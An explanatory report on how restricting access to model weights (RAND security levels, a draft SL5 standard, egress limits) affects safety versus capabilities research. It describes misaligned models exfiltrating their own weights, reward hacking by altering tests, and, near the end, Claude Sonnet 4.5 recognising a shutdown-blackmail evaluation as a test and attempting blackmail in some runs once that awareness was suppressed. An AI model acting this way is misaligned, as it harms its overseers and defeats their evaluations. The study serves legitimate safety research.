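# Whether restricting access to model weights slows safety research more than capabilities research

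## Model weights and the restrictions laboratories place on access to them

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence system learns during training. A large language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. To prevent theft and misuse, the companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier laboratories, restrict which people and programs can access the weights. Some researchers object that these restrictions hinder safety research, which studies whether models are dangerous and how to make them behave as intended, more than capabilities research, which makes models more capable. Most of the restrictions come from ordinary computer security.

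### Why the file is worth stealing

A thief who has a model's weights has nearly everything needed to run it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, compared what it takes to train a model with what it takes to run one. Training needs huge amounts of data, know-how and computing power, and reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy needs only the model's architecture and computing power, at an estimated cost of less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). An attacker may be able to infer the architecture, which is the arrangement of layers into which the weights fit, from the file itself. The thief can also retrain the model and run it without the laboratory's filters and monitoring. A leak is permanent, and by 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two,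 in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked.

The size of the weight file makes it harder to steal. A model with one trillion weights, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, takes up 2 terabytes. But a thief may not need to take that much. RAND points out that models still perform decently with each weight rounded to 4 bits, which reduces the same model to 500 gigabytes. Many models also use only some of their parts for any given input, so a quarter of the file might be dangerous. That would be 125 gigabytes, which is still a lot to smuggle out unnoticed.

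Laboratories can restrict access to model weights much more easily than access to research know-how, because weights are a single digital object. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), know-how is spread across source code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and some of it can leak in one brief chat.

### Five levels of security

RAND sorts protection into five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

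| Level | Attackers the system should stop | What a researcher notices |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Login rules and an access log |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights stay on servers, never on a laptop |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and the laboratory's own insiders | No direct reading of the weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output, vetted software only |
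| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Work in person, on a sealed network, never alone |

Researchers' daily work changes most at SL3. Below that level, someone with permission can load the model and inspect any part of it. From SL3 on, even authorised users may not read the weights directly, because anyone who can read them can easily copy them. RAND offers three ways to work under this restriction: an interface that security staff have checked and that hides the weights, a server that runs any code but lets out very little data, or an isolated network where researchers may work freely but carry nothing electronic in or out. RAND adds that many existing workflows satisfy none of the three, and gives as examples popular software for debugging and for interpretability, the research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. This weakly suggests that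 the restrictions burden safety research more, although capabilities engineers also need debugging software.

At SL5, the weights can be kept only on a completely isolated network or inside a tamper-proof hardware module that can only run the model and fine-tune it (train it further on selected data). RAND expected products to run on such modules, and training and part or all of research to move to the isolated network. It said some types of interpretability work would have to move there. All users combined could transfer no more than 50 gigabytes a month out of that network.

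Nobody had built SL5 security in 2024, and RAND called it impossible at the time. Laboratories do not publish their security levels. *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, includes a guess that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. If that is roughly right, the strictest rules are still only planned, and the change that matters for research now is at SL3.

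### What a researcher meets on the way to the weights

Researchers must be on an approved list to access model weights. Security teams follow the principle of least privilege, which RAND includes from SL1 upwards: people and programs get only the access their job requires. At SL3, RAND suggests caps of 100 people who may run arbitrary code with limited output, 50 who may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 who may make copies. A short list guards against bribed, blackmailed or planted employees, and leaves outsiders fewer accounts to steal. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about the numbers. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the list shrinks to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The cap matters for the comparison between safety and capabilities research because it forces a choice between teams,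 and RAND's only criterion for flexible access is "a concrete need".

The researcher then has to go to the machines that hold the weights. At SL3, nothing less secure runs alongside the weights on these machines. At SL4, the machines are physically isolated except for a few managed connections, and at SL5, the research machines have no outside connection. Isolation stops remote attackers who get in through a software flaw and move from machine to machine. Central storage addresses a simpler problem, extra copies forgotten on poorly secured servers.

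Laboratories approve code because isolation does little against a program that the researcher brings in. Some programs contain malicious code written by someone else. RAND cites a 2018 case in which an attacker slipped bitcoin-stealing code into a component of a widely used open-source package. Nobody noticed for nearly two months, and by then the code had gone out in 8 million downloads. Other programs leak weights without appearing to copy them. RAND's example is code that returns a single weight by its position, which is harmless if run once but reveals the whole model if run often enough. Code that scores the model with any formula the user chooses, and returns the score, can be abused in the same way. By SL4, only vetted applications may run on devices with access to the weights. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict review, because they depend on so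 much outside software. A laboratory would have to secure them at great effort or write its own.

Approved code may still need a person's approval before it can access the weights. At SL3, at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and security staff review sensitive actions before they happen, which RAND concedes may cause "a significant delay". SL4 adds a waiting period, for example 24 hours, before any change to the code that guards the weights takes effect. These rules stop a lone insider, and the waiting period also stops an attacker who controls several employees' computers from using them overnight to propose and approve a malicious change.

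If an attacker gets past the other defences, the last barrier is the egress limit, a cap on the data that can leave. RAND gives the example of a server that releases 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. At that rate, extracting even the 500-gigabyte version of a trillion-weight model would take more than 140 years. RAND also suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need about 42 years to take those 500 gigabytes, but all 50 accounts together could move 600 gigabytes in a year. RAND's other suggested limit is a yearly total of less than 1 percent of the weights' size, which for a 2-terabyte model is less than 20 gigabytes for all researchers combined. The 50-account quota would therefore let researchers take away more than 30 times as much data to analyse. RAND's experts argued heatedly over egress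 limits. Some called them incredibly useful and nearly painless, while others called them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate work.

The last measure is continuous logging. It deters employees who know about it and exposes gradual theft, which may appear as a slow rise in traffic over many sessions, but it doesn't block anything by itself. At SL4, RAND calls for every interaction to match a known pattern of use, with an alert for anything else. Routine jobs would rarely trigger an alert, but exploratory research of any kind would do so fairly often because it involves trying things nobody has tried.

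### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn RAND's top security level, SL5, into a plan that laboratories can build from. Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from frontier laboratories and wants any laboratory to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The standard is a preliminary draft (version 0.1) and is not binding, but it is still the most concrete description of what strict protection would mean for research.

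The plan has two layers. The outer layer is a network with no internet connection, which staff can reach only from physically hardened rooms without wireless devices. The inner layer consists of weight enclaves, isolated zones within that network that hold the weights of the models a laboratory has decided to protect at this level. All work that needs direct access to those weights happens inside an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues list training, inference (running the model), fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's computations piece by piece. The same rules apply to all four. Staff must test and cryptographically sign all code before it enters, and they may not code interactively by typing a few lines, looking at the result and typing a few more.

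The chips would check signatures too, even on the small programs that carry out single operations, because an attacker could combine individually harmless operations to create a leak. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether such checks are feasible for the expected workloads, including interpretability.

The outer layer has looser restrictions. Confined machines there may run code that humans have not fully reviewed, and the main use expected in the draft is AI models that write and run their own research experiments. Less sensitive models may also be kept there. So whichever field can do more of its work without the strongest models' weights would slow down less.

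The enclaves' limits on outbound data would affect capabilities and safety research differently. Each enclave must fit in one building, and any data above the bandwidth cap must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, and they speculate about exchanging training updates daily on physical media. This limitation would affect capabilities research first. To save bandwidth, they also suggest that laboratories remove a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. Some alignment researchers study that reasoning, and they would have to analyze it inside the enclave.

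The draft does not distinguish between purposes, so an interpretability researcher and a pretraining engineer who both need the weights must get the same signature and stay under the same cap. If such rules slow safety research more, it must be because the two kinds of research differ in how often their code changes, how much data they have to take out, and how much of the work can be done elsewhere.

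### Protection from theft and containment of models

The discussion so far has concerned theft by people. Laboratories also worry about what the models themselves might do, so they use containment, which limits the tools, files and networks a running model can reach and, in the extreme case, prevents it from running at all. An employee could still copy the weights to a hard drive after the model was cut off from the internet, and a model could still misuse the tools it already has even if no researcher were allowed to read the weights file.

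For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research what the field should do first. The ten most important areas include hardware that protects weights from theft, and the ten most cost-effective include modelling how AI systems could attack the infrastructure that hosts them. Both are relevant when a model tries to copy its own weights out. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a distinct form of insider threat. They expect defences against states to cover much of this threat, but their draft does not yet include measures specific to it.

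An egress limit serves both purposes, which is one reason laboratories often introduce the two kinds of measure together. Both kinds slow research, but wider access to the weights will not help a safety team that is waiting because its laboratory has halted all runs in which models use tools. The measures that Anthropic and OpenAI took in 2026 need to be sorted into these two kinds before they are counted as evidence about weight access.

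### Safety research, capabilities research and product work

Safety research includes interpretability, alignment research (work on making models act as intended and on detecting when they do not) and testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. For example, a researcher might record a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on a particular input, to see whether it detects that it is being tested. Capabilities research aims to make models more able through pretraining (the first and longest stage of training), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), better architectures or greater efficiency. An example is trying out a new reward scheme to get a model to solve more programming problems. Product work turns a finished model into something customers use, for example by connecting it to an email program.

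RAND groups access to weights by where it happens: training, the research environment, internal deployment, public deployment and deployment on a customer's own machines. Product work happens mostly in the last three. Safety and capabilities researchers both work in the first two, often with the same machines and tools, and some projects belong to both fields. A team that fine-tunes a model to follow instructions more faithfully is doing alignment research, and is probably also making the model more useful.

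## What it means for restrictions to slow safety research more

In a 2025 essay, *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, Dan Braun writes that strict security would slow both safety and capabilities research, but "may have a stronger effect on safety research". Braun is a researcher at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, but he was giving his own opinion rather than Apollo's. He had in mind SL5, the top of RAND's security scale, and he thinks many people in the field underestimate how much strict security would slow research. He offers reasons but no measurements, and he thinks laboratories should accept the slowdown anyway.

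### Braun's list of frictions

Braun worries most about access to the newest models. A laboratory can't let many people run many kinds of experiment on its latest model without greatly raising the risk of theft. But nobody has a general theory of how to align AI systems, and Braun doesn't expect one for several years. Until then, he thinks, most safety research will mean experimenting on the most intelligent model available, for example by giving it a new kind of safety training to see how it responds. His examples of work that needs such access are control (preventing a model from doing harm even if it tries to), monitoring, and scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks that people can't easily check). He says companies pursue these more than other safety research, and that they are the most promising if very powerful AI arrives soon.

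He adds several other frictions, most of which affect every researcher.

| Friction | Whom it slows |
|---|---|
| Narrow access to the newest models as objects of study | Mainly safety research, in Braun's account |
| Limits on exporting data from experiments | Everyone, but perhaps interpretability most |
| Waiting for someone to approve an experiment or tool, or to undo a mistaken lock on a workspace | Everyone |
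| Little or no help from the newest models as research assistants | Everyone |
| Fewer colleagues to consult about an idea | Everyone |
| Fewer results from other teams | Everyone |
| Lower morale, because of divided teams and constant interruptions | Everyone |

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage also expects secrecy to slow both research and products, because fewer people look at each problem when a company divides up information about its models and algorithms.

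Laboratories could recover some of the help they lose from the newest models. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a protected model could write a high-level plan for an experiment, and less capable models outside the weight enclave could carry it out. This would work best for experiments that don't themselves need the protected model.

### The four premises

Most of Braun's frictions would slow both fields, so his list alone doesn't establish that safety research would slow down more. That conclusion needs four premises:

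1. Safety research needs deep access to a model, including its weights and activations as well as its answers.
2. Safety research needs the newest and most capable models.
3. Capabilities research needs less of both.
4. No substitute, such as a remote interface or a weaker model, is good enough for safety research.

If all four premises are true, restrictions slow safety research more than capabilities research. Without the premise about capabilities research, the other three would show only that restrictions slow safety research. Braun doesn't defend this premise, which is far from obvious because training a model means changing its weights.

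Brundage writes that almost all uses of AI, even by researchers at the companies that build it, require no direct access to the weights. If he is right, restricting access to weights might slow both safety and capabilities research only a little. But he is talking about uses in general, and the few that do require the weights could include most of an interpretability team's work.

The same project also has to need both deep access and a new model. A researcher who traces the internal computations of an old model that anyone can download has deep access without needing restricted weights. Someone who tests whether the newest model will help with a cyberattack may need only to send it requests and read its answers. Strict weight security would harm neither project much. The argument is strongest for work that needs to look inside the newest model, such as checking its activations for signs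 of deception that don't appear in its answers.

### How much longer a project takes

A simple formula connects these premises to a delay. Suppose that a share *f* of a project's time goes on steps that the restrictions affect, and that each of those steps now takes *k* times as long. The rest of the project, 1 − *f*, takes as long as before, and the affected part grows from *f* to *kf*. The whole project therefore takes

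1 − *f* + *kf* = 1 + *f*(*k* − 1)

times as long as it used to.

In an example with invented numbers, the affected steps take three times as long in both fields (*k* = 3). If those steps normally make up 60 percent of a safety project (*f* = 0.6), the project takes 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.2 times as long. If they make up 20 percent of a capabilities project, it takes 1.4 times as long. Needing deep access or new models raises *f*. A good substitute lowers *f* because the researcher can do some of the work elsewhere, and a well-designed remote interface may lower *k*.

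The two fields may also differ in *k*, even under identical rules. If an approval takes a day, an experiment that used to take 2 hours now takes 26, so *k* is 13. The same approval before a 30-day training run makes *k* only about 1.03. Approval rules therefore slow research most when experiments are short and each result determines what to try next. Much safety research works this way, but capabilities researchers also run many small trials. Researchers in both fields can lose less time by submitting several experiments at once or working on something else while they wait.

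The formula leaves out projects that researchers abandon or never start. *Structured Access for Third Party Research* draws on a review of published papers and interviews with AI researchers about how they use models. It reports that limited access curtails some projects and considerably influences which research agendas people choose. The study concerned researchers outside the laboratories, who usually have less access than employees, but a safety team inside a laboratory could also choose its agenda to fit its access. If the team replaces the question it most wanted to answer with one that needs no restricted model, its projects may finish on time, and the formula will then show no loss.

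### Three meanings of "more"

People who agree on *f* and *k* could still disagree about which field loses more. The most natural reading of Braun's claim is that restrictions delay a typical safety project by a larger factor than a typical capabilities project. The claim could also be about the total amount of research lost in each field. Suppose the laboratory in the example employs 50 safety researchers and 500 capabilities researchers.

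| | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 50 | 500 |
| Share of project time affected (*f*) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Time per project, compared with before | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Share of output lost | 55% | 29% |
| Loss, in researchers' output | about 27 people | about 143 people |

If a team's projects take 2.2 times as long, it finishes 1/2.2, or about 45 percent, as many in a year. Safety research loses nearly twice as large a share of its output as capabilities research does, but capabilities research loses more than five times as much output in total.

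The total research lost in each field depends heavily on how many people work in it. In this example, once capabilities projects take about 11 percent longer, that field loses the output of 50 people, equal to that of the whole safety team. Dean (2025) assumed in *Security Forecast* that around 1,000 employees at leading US companies could interact with model weights in their daily research. If a company with that many such employees adopted RAND's suggested cap of 100 people who may run arbitrary code, about 900 would lose that ability. Unless most of them worked on safety, the larger total loss would probably fall on other research. Dean's figure is an assumption, so it indicates only the rough scale.

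A third meaning of "more" is that restrictions make safety research fall behind the models it has to make safe. The other two comparisons don't settle whether safety research will be ready when the laboratory needs it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this by comparing a "safety range", which safety research extends, with a "capability frontier", which AI research in general advances. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) uses a similar standard. In August 2026 the company announced that it had temporarily slowed scaling its models because its monitoring, alignment and security "must stay ahead" of the growing risks.

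A restriction can slow safety research more than capabilities research without making it fall behind. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a laboratory builds a new model every 8 months and its safety team needs 4 months to study each one. If restrictions slow the two fields by the factors above, a new model arrives every 11.2 months and the safety work takes 8.8, so the team still finishes in time. If the safety work had needed 6 months at first, it would now take 13.2, and the team, which used to finish 2 months early, would finish 2 months late.

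Slower capabilities research also gives safety researchers more time with each generation of models. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use AI systems of a given level for safety research before better ones replace them. By the same reasoning, if restrictions make each generation last 1.4 times as long, safety researchers get 40 percent more time with it. Whether they can use that time depends on how much access they still have.

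The example assumes that no competitor moves faster. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that follows the laboratories' safety policies, argues that a company adopting SL5 alone would become less competitive. If its rivals kept building a new model every 8 months, the company might feel pressure to loosen the restrictions or shorten its safety work. But AI Lab Watch also argues that a developer whose models greatly speed up AI research can't give safety much priority without losing the race if thieves can immediately take those models. On this third measure, the effect of restrictions depends partly on what other laboratories do and on whether the restrictions prevent theft.

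### Work that serves both safety and capabilities

All three comparisons require someone to decide which projects count as safety research, and researchers don't agree on how. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes this lack of consensus and proposes counting a project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. This rule is simple, but many projects have several aims, and a laboratory has a reason to emphasise the most attractive one.

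In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues statistically combined chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability into one capabilities score for each model. They then compared the models' ranking on that score with their rankings on various safety benchmarks. Two popular tests of alignment with human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, had correlations of 79 and 62 percent with general capabilities. The capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so the alignment tests looked much like further capabilities tests. Ren and colleagues propose reserving the name "safety research" for goals that are measurably separate from general capabilities.

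Their models date from 2024 or earlier. More capable models can also be less safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that one could judge GPT-5 less safe than the much weaker GPT-2, because only GPT-5 is capable enough to help design a weapon. A correlation also describes a test and doesn't show what access a research team needs.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) suggests another way to separate safety from capabilities research, by the kind of evidence a project has to produce. Mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, while alignment research has to show that nobody can make the system behave in certain ways. If a model passes 99.9 percent of its tests, a capabilities researcher can report a success, but a safety researcher has to investigate the remaining 0.1 percent. This distinction is the most useful one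 for questions of access, because ruling out a behaviour in a particular model usually takes many attempts to provoke it in that model.

Fixes for reward hacking are hard to classify by any of these methods. Reward hacking is getting a high reward in training without doing what the developers wanted. For example, a model asked to repair a program might alter the tests so that the broken program passes. OpenAI treats reducing such behaviour as alignment work and does it during reinforcement learning, which also makes its models more capable. A successful fix makes the model both more trustworthy and better at programming, so the work belongs to both fields if classified by its aim. If classified by the evidence it requires, it is capabilities research when the team shows that the model now solves more problems without cheating, and safety research when the team tries to rule out remaining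 ways to cheat.

Monitoring causes a different difficulty because capabilities research can depend on it. OpenAI requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for its stronger models, and estimates that this adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. The system's first stage checks a model's internal activity at every token it produces. A restriction that delays the team building the monitor may also delay a training run that cannot start without it. The formula would miss this second delay because it treats projects as independent.

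How researchers are classified affects the total losses much more than the proportional ones. Suppose that 100 of the 500 capabilities researchers in the example work on reward hacking, which could count as either field, and that restrictions affect 60 percent of their project time, as they do for the safety team. If these 100 count as capabilities researchers, capabilities research loses the output of about 169 people and safety research loses that of 27. If they count as safety researchers, the totals are about 114 and 82. Safety research loses 55 percent of its output either way, while capabilities research loses 34 percent in the first case and 29 percent in the second. Moving mixed projects from one field to the other can't make capabilities research lose the larger share, as long as the share of output those projects lose is between those of the two fields.

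## What access to a model interpretability and alignment research need

The first of the four premises is that safety research needs deep access to a model. "Deep access" covers several permissions, and a security team can grant one without the others. The team may let a researcher send prompts and read the answers (sampling), train the model further, read or change its activations while it runs, compute gradients, or read the weights themselves. Gradients measure how much an output would change if one internal number changed slightly. Researchers compute them by working backwards through the model from its output.

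Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, divide access in much the same way but add a category for information about the model, such as its training data. All of this work requires a machine that holds the weights, even if the researcher only wants an answer to a prompt. Security depends mainly on whether the researcher's own code can reach the weights.

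### Seven methods, from shallow to deep

Behavioural tests require only the ability to sample from a model. Researchers send it prompts and study its answers, sometimes along with the probability of each word it could have chosen. Researchers whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed thought they could still learn a lot from such tests. But the answers don't show why a model behaves as it does, and some abilities appear only after further training, so a test of the unmodified model can miss them.

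Behavioural tests can sometimes compete with methods that use a model's internals. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) describes a study of whether models express the right degree of confidence in their answers. The study's technique used only prompts and repeated sampling, and it did not do significantly worse than methods with full access.

Alignment researchers also train flaws into models to test whether detection methods can find them. They train a copy of a model on examples or rewards that produce a known fault, such as sabotaged code. They need to be able to start a training run, but they don't need to see the resulting weights. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which researchers weakened the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, through the company's public training service, using only a handful of examples. As of June 2025, that service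 accepted at most 512 megabytes of data by default, offered three preset training methods and showed nothing of the model's internals. Researchers need more access than that to invent a training method or watch a flaw form inside the model.

Probes are the simplest method that looks inside. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model recognises a test. They run it on some prompts that are tests and some that aren't, record its activations at one layer, and fit a small classifier such as

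*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations for one token, *w* is a list of coefficients of the same length, *b* is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. *p* is the estimated probability that the prompt is a test. This requires permission to read activations, although Bucknall and Trager point out that a program could train the probe without showing the activations to the researcher.

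Steering changes the activations while the model is running. Researchers choose a direction *v* that they associate with a concept, and replace *h* with

*h* + α*v*

where α sets the strength. They then read the answer to see what changed. A negative α weakens the concept, and removing the whole component of *h* along *v* is called ablation. Steering requires permission to write to the activations. Researchers usually need to read some activations first, to find *v*.

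Individual activations are hard to interpret because a model spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of entries from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction, called a feature, and almost all of the *f* values are zero for any one token. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "legal language" or "flattery". The method builds a dictionary of these features from a huge number of activations, and it doesn't require reading the weights.

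Circuit tracing follows how features combine to produce one answer. For a given prompt, it produces a diagram whose arrows show how strongly each feature influenced later ones. Drawing the arrows requires access to activations, gradients and usually the weights that connect the layers. The researcher can then check an arrow by intervening, for instance by copying activations from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought software could map which parts of a model matter without revealing the numbers. Another objected that any such tool would still reveal a lot about the architecture.

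Finally, researchers can analyse the weights directly. For example, they can use the matrices that connect the parts of a model to calculate which parts amplify a given feature. They may not need any prompts.

| Method | What the researcher's code has to do | How the work usually proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Send prompts, read answers | Large batches planned in advance |
| Training in a flaw | Train a copy of the model | Long runs with few decisions in between |
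| Probes | Read activations | One recording, then many quick trials on saved data |
| Steering | Change activations during a run | Rapid trial and error with directions and strengths |
| Sparse autoencoders | Read activations in very large numbers | One long training run, then browsing |
| Circuit tracing | Read and change activations, compute gradients, usually read weights | One prompt at a time, each result suggesting the next |
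| Weight analysis | Read weights | Calculations on a fixed file |

Interpretability therefore needs much more than a model's answers, but most of its methods need activations rather than the weights themselves. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees said in 2023 that all interpretability techniques were based on activations. If the laboratory builds an approved way to work with activations and gradients, a rule against reading the weights, like RAND's at SL3, would directly block only the last method and much of circuit tracing.

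### How much data the activations take up

Activations take up far more space than the text that produces them. *Llama Scope* (2024), a project that trained sparse autoencoders on an 8-billion-weight model from Meta, needed 2 bytes to store a token of text and about 8,000 bytes to store the activations for that token. This difference makes egress limits a particular problem for interpretability.

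Suppose one layer of a model produces 10,000 activations per token, each stored in 2 bytes. One million tokens, a reasonable amount for training a probe, would then produce 20 gigabytes of activations. Five hundred million tokens, a common amount for training a sparse autoencoder, would produce 10 terabytes, five times the size of a 2-terabyte weight file. The table shows how long various files would take to leave an enclave under a hypothetical limit of 10 gigabytes a day.

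| What leaves the enclave | Size | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A finished probe | 20 kilobytes | Less than a second |
| A finished sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features | 2.6 gigabytes | About 6 hours |
| 1 million activations | 20 gigabytes | 2 days |
| The model's weights | 2 terabytes | 200 days |
| 500 million activations | 10 terabytes | 1,000 days |

(Here "one activation" means the whole list of 10,000 numbers for a token.)

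The laboratory can't solve this by raising the limit, because a limit high enough to export the 10 terabytes in a month would also allow someone to export the weights in six days. It also can't easily exempt activations, because 20 gigabytes of activations look much like 20 gigabytes of disguised weights to a security guard, and that would be 1 percent of the model. RAND's suggested yearly limit for the whole laboratory, less than 1 percent of the weights' size, is too low to export the data for this one probe.

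*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) used up to 500 million tokens from a small Google model, though some of its main results needed only 50 million. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, used much more, between 4 and 16 billion tokens for each autoencoder. Storing the activations for 8 billion tokens from a single point in the 9-billion-weight model took about 110 terabytes, roughly 6,000 times the space of the model's weights, which take up about 18 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. The total for all the layers and recording points in the two smaller Gemma 2 models was about 19,000 terabytes.

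Using a trained sparse autoencoder takes much less data than training one. To evaluate published autoencoders, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 50,000 activations for calibration and up to 100,000 more for testing. At a width of 10,000, all 150,000 activations would take up 3 gigabytes, and exporting them from the enclave would take about seven hours.

All these waiting times assume that researchers take the activations out of the enclave and analyse them elsewhere. If the analysis runs inside the enclave, the egress limit applies only to the results, and the first two rows of the table show how small those can be. Researchers already have a practical reason to keep activations close to the machines that use them. *Gemma Scope* reports that training one sparse autoencoder on the 9-billion-weight model at full speed required reading more than a gigabyte of activations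 per second. *Llama Scope* didn't save its activations at all. The language model filled a temporary store with activations, the autoencoder trained on them, and the model refilled the store once the autoencoder had used half of them.

The egress limit is therefore a serious obstacle only for a laboratory that keeps its analysis tools outside the enclave. Moving them inside requires spare computing power and perhaps a lot of storage in the enclave, and security staff have to approve the software. The delay then comes from code review, and its length depends on how often the researchers change their code.

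### What published research has used

Two studies have counted the kinds of model access that researchers use. Bucknall and Trager started with safety papers published since 2020 by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and two smaller organisations, Redwood Research and Conjecture. They added papers that cited these and removed the less relevant ones, leaving 66, which they sorted by research area and by how the researchers accessed the model. An API here is an online service that gives access to a model while its owner keeps the weights.

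| Research area | Own organisation's model | Open model | API | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Robustness | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

None of the 44 papers on alignment or interpretability relied on an API alone. Almost three quarters of the alignment papers fine-tuned a model, while reading and changing a model's internals was most common in interpretability. Most of the papers that used only an API were on evaluation, which mostly means behavioural testing. The sample is fairly informative about laboratories, because 37 of the 66 papers came from private firms, and 26 of those 37 studied a model the firm had built.

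These counts show what researchers used, which may be more than they needed. An employee with full access has little reason to find out whether an API would be enough. The APIs of the time also offered very little, so the zeros in the table partly reflect what companies chose to sell. The 12 interviews are better evidence of need, and they are consistent with the counts. One researcher said that for interpretability "you'd need everything", including full access to the model's code, but added that an API might be able to support some of this work in future.

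Miller and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology searched research of all kinds for papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned any of eight families of open models. They read the most cited ones and kept 258 that used the models in ways that require the weights. Of these, 67 percent fine-tuned a model, 27 percent examined its internals, 27 percent compressed it to run with less computing power, and 16 percent modified it in some other way. Many papers did more than one of these.

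For comparison, Miller and colleagues also examined papers on closed models, which people can use only through a website or an API. All 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3 prompted the model, and none fine-tuned it. They had to search separately for papers that fine-tuned a closed model, and the eight they found all used models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. They judged that, for most of the open-model papers that involved fine-tuning or examining internals, researchers could not have done the same work through OpenAI's service.

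The percentages don't measure how much of all research needs weights, because the study left out open-model papers that only used prompts. They also provide little evidence about laboratories, since 87 percent of the papers had at least one author at an educational institution. Nor do they separate safety research from capabilities research. Compression, which was as common as examining internals, mainly makes models cheaper to run, and much of the fine-tuning was meant to improve performance in subjects such as chemistry or mathematics. The study therefore supports the premise that some safety research needs deep access, but it also shows that other research needs the same access.

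In 2023, the researchers who needed the deepest access to models seldom needed the most capable ones. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees said no interpretability technique was mature enough to be computationally feasible on the largest models. Most interpretability work used toy models, some with a single layer.

### Looking inside production models in 2026

By 2026 this had changed. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of Claude models that their employer, Anthropic, had released as products. They did most of the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key results on other models, including the larger Opus 4.5.

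Their main tool, the Jacobian lens, translates a model's activations into a list of words that those activations make the model more likely to say, now or later. To build it, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the activations near the end of the model. They averaged this effect over many texts, which gave a matrix *J* for each layer. To read a list of activations *h*, they compute

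softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

where norm rescales the numbers, *W* is the model's own matrix for turning activations into word scores, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The words with the highest proportions are the reading.

Building the lens takes a lot of computation but little data. The researchers used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. For each text, they ran the model forward, saved its activations, and then ran one backward pass per activation dimension. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of dimensions in Claude's activations, but 10,000 would mean 10 million backward passes, which the researchers could run in batches. At 2 bytes per number, the matrix for one layer would then be 200 megabytes. An egress limit would hardly affect this method, but a ban on computing gradients would stop it.

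The clearest demonstration of what internal access adds is a test of whether Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail someone. The model plays an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, so a behavioural test would have given it a perfect score. But the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments from the model's activations and repeated the test. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs (7 percent).

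This result required permission to compute gradients and to read and change activations in Sonnet 4.5 itself. The experiment showed that the perfect score depended partly on the model's recognition of the test, which would have been much harder to establish with prompts alone. It doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail 7 percent of real executives, because the researchers had put the model into a state that it might never reach in normal use. Even with the words removed, it refused in the large majority of runs.

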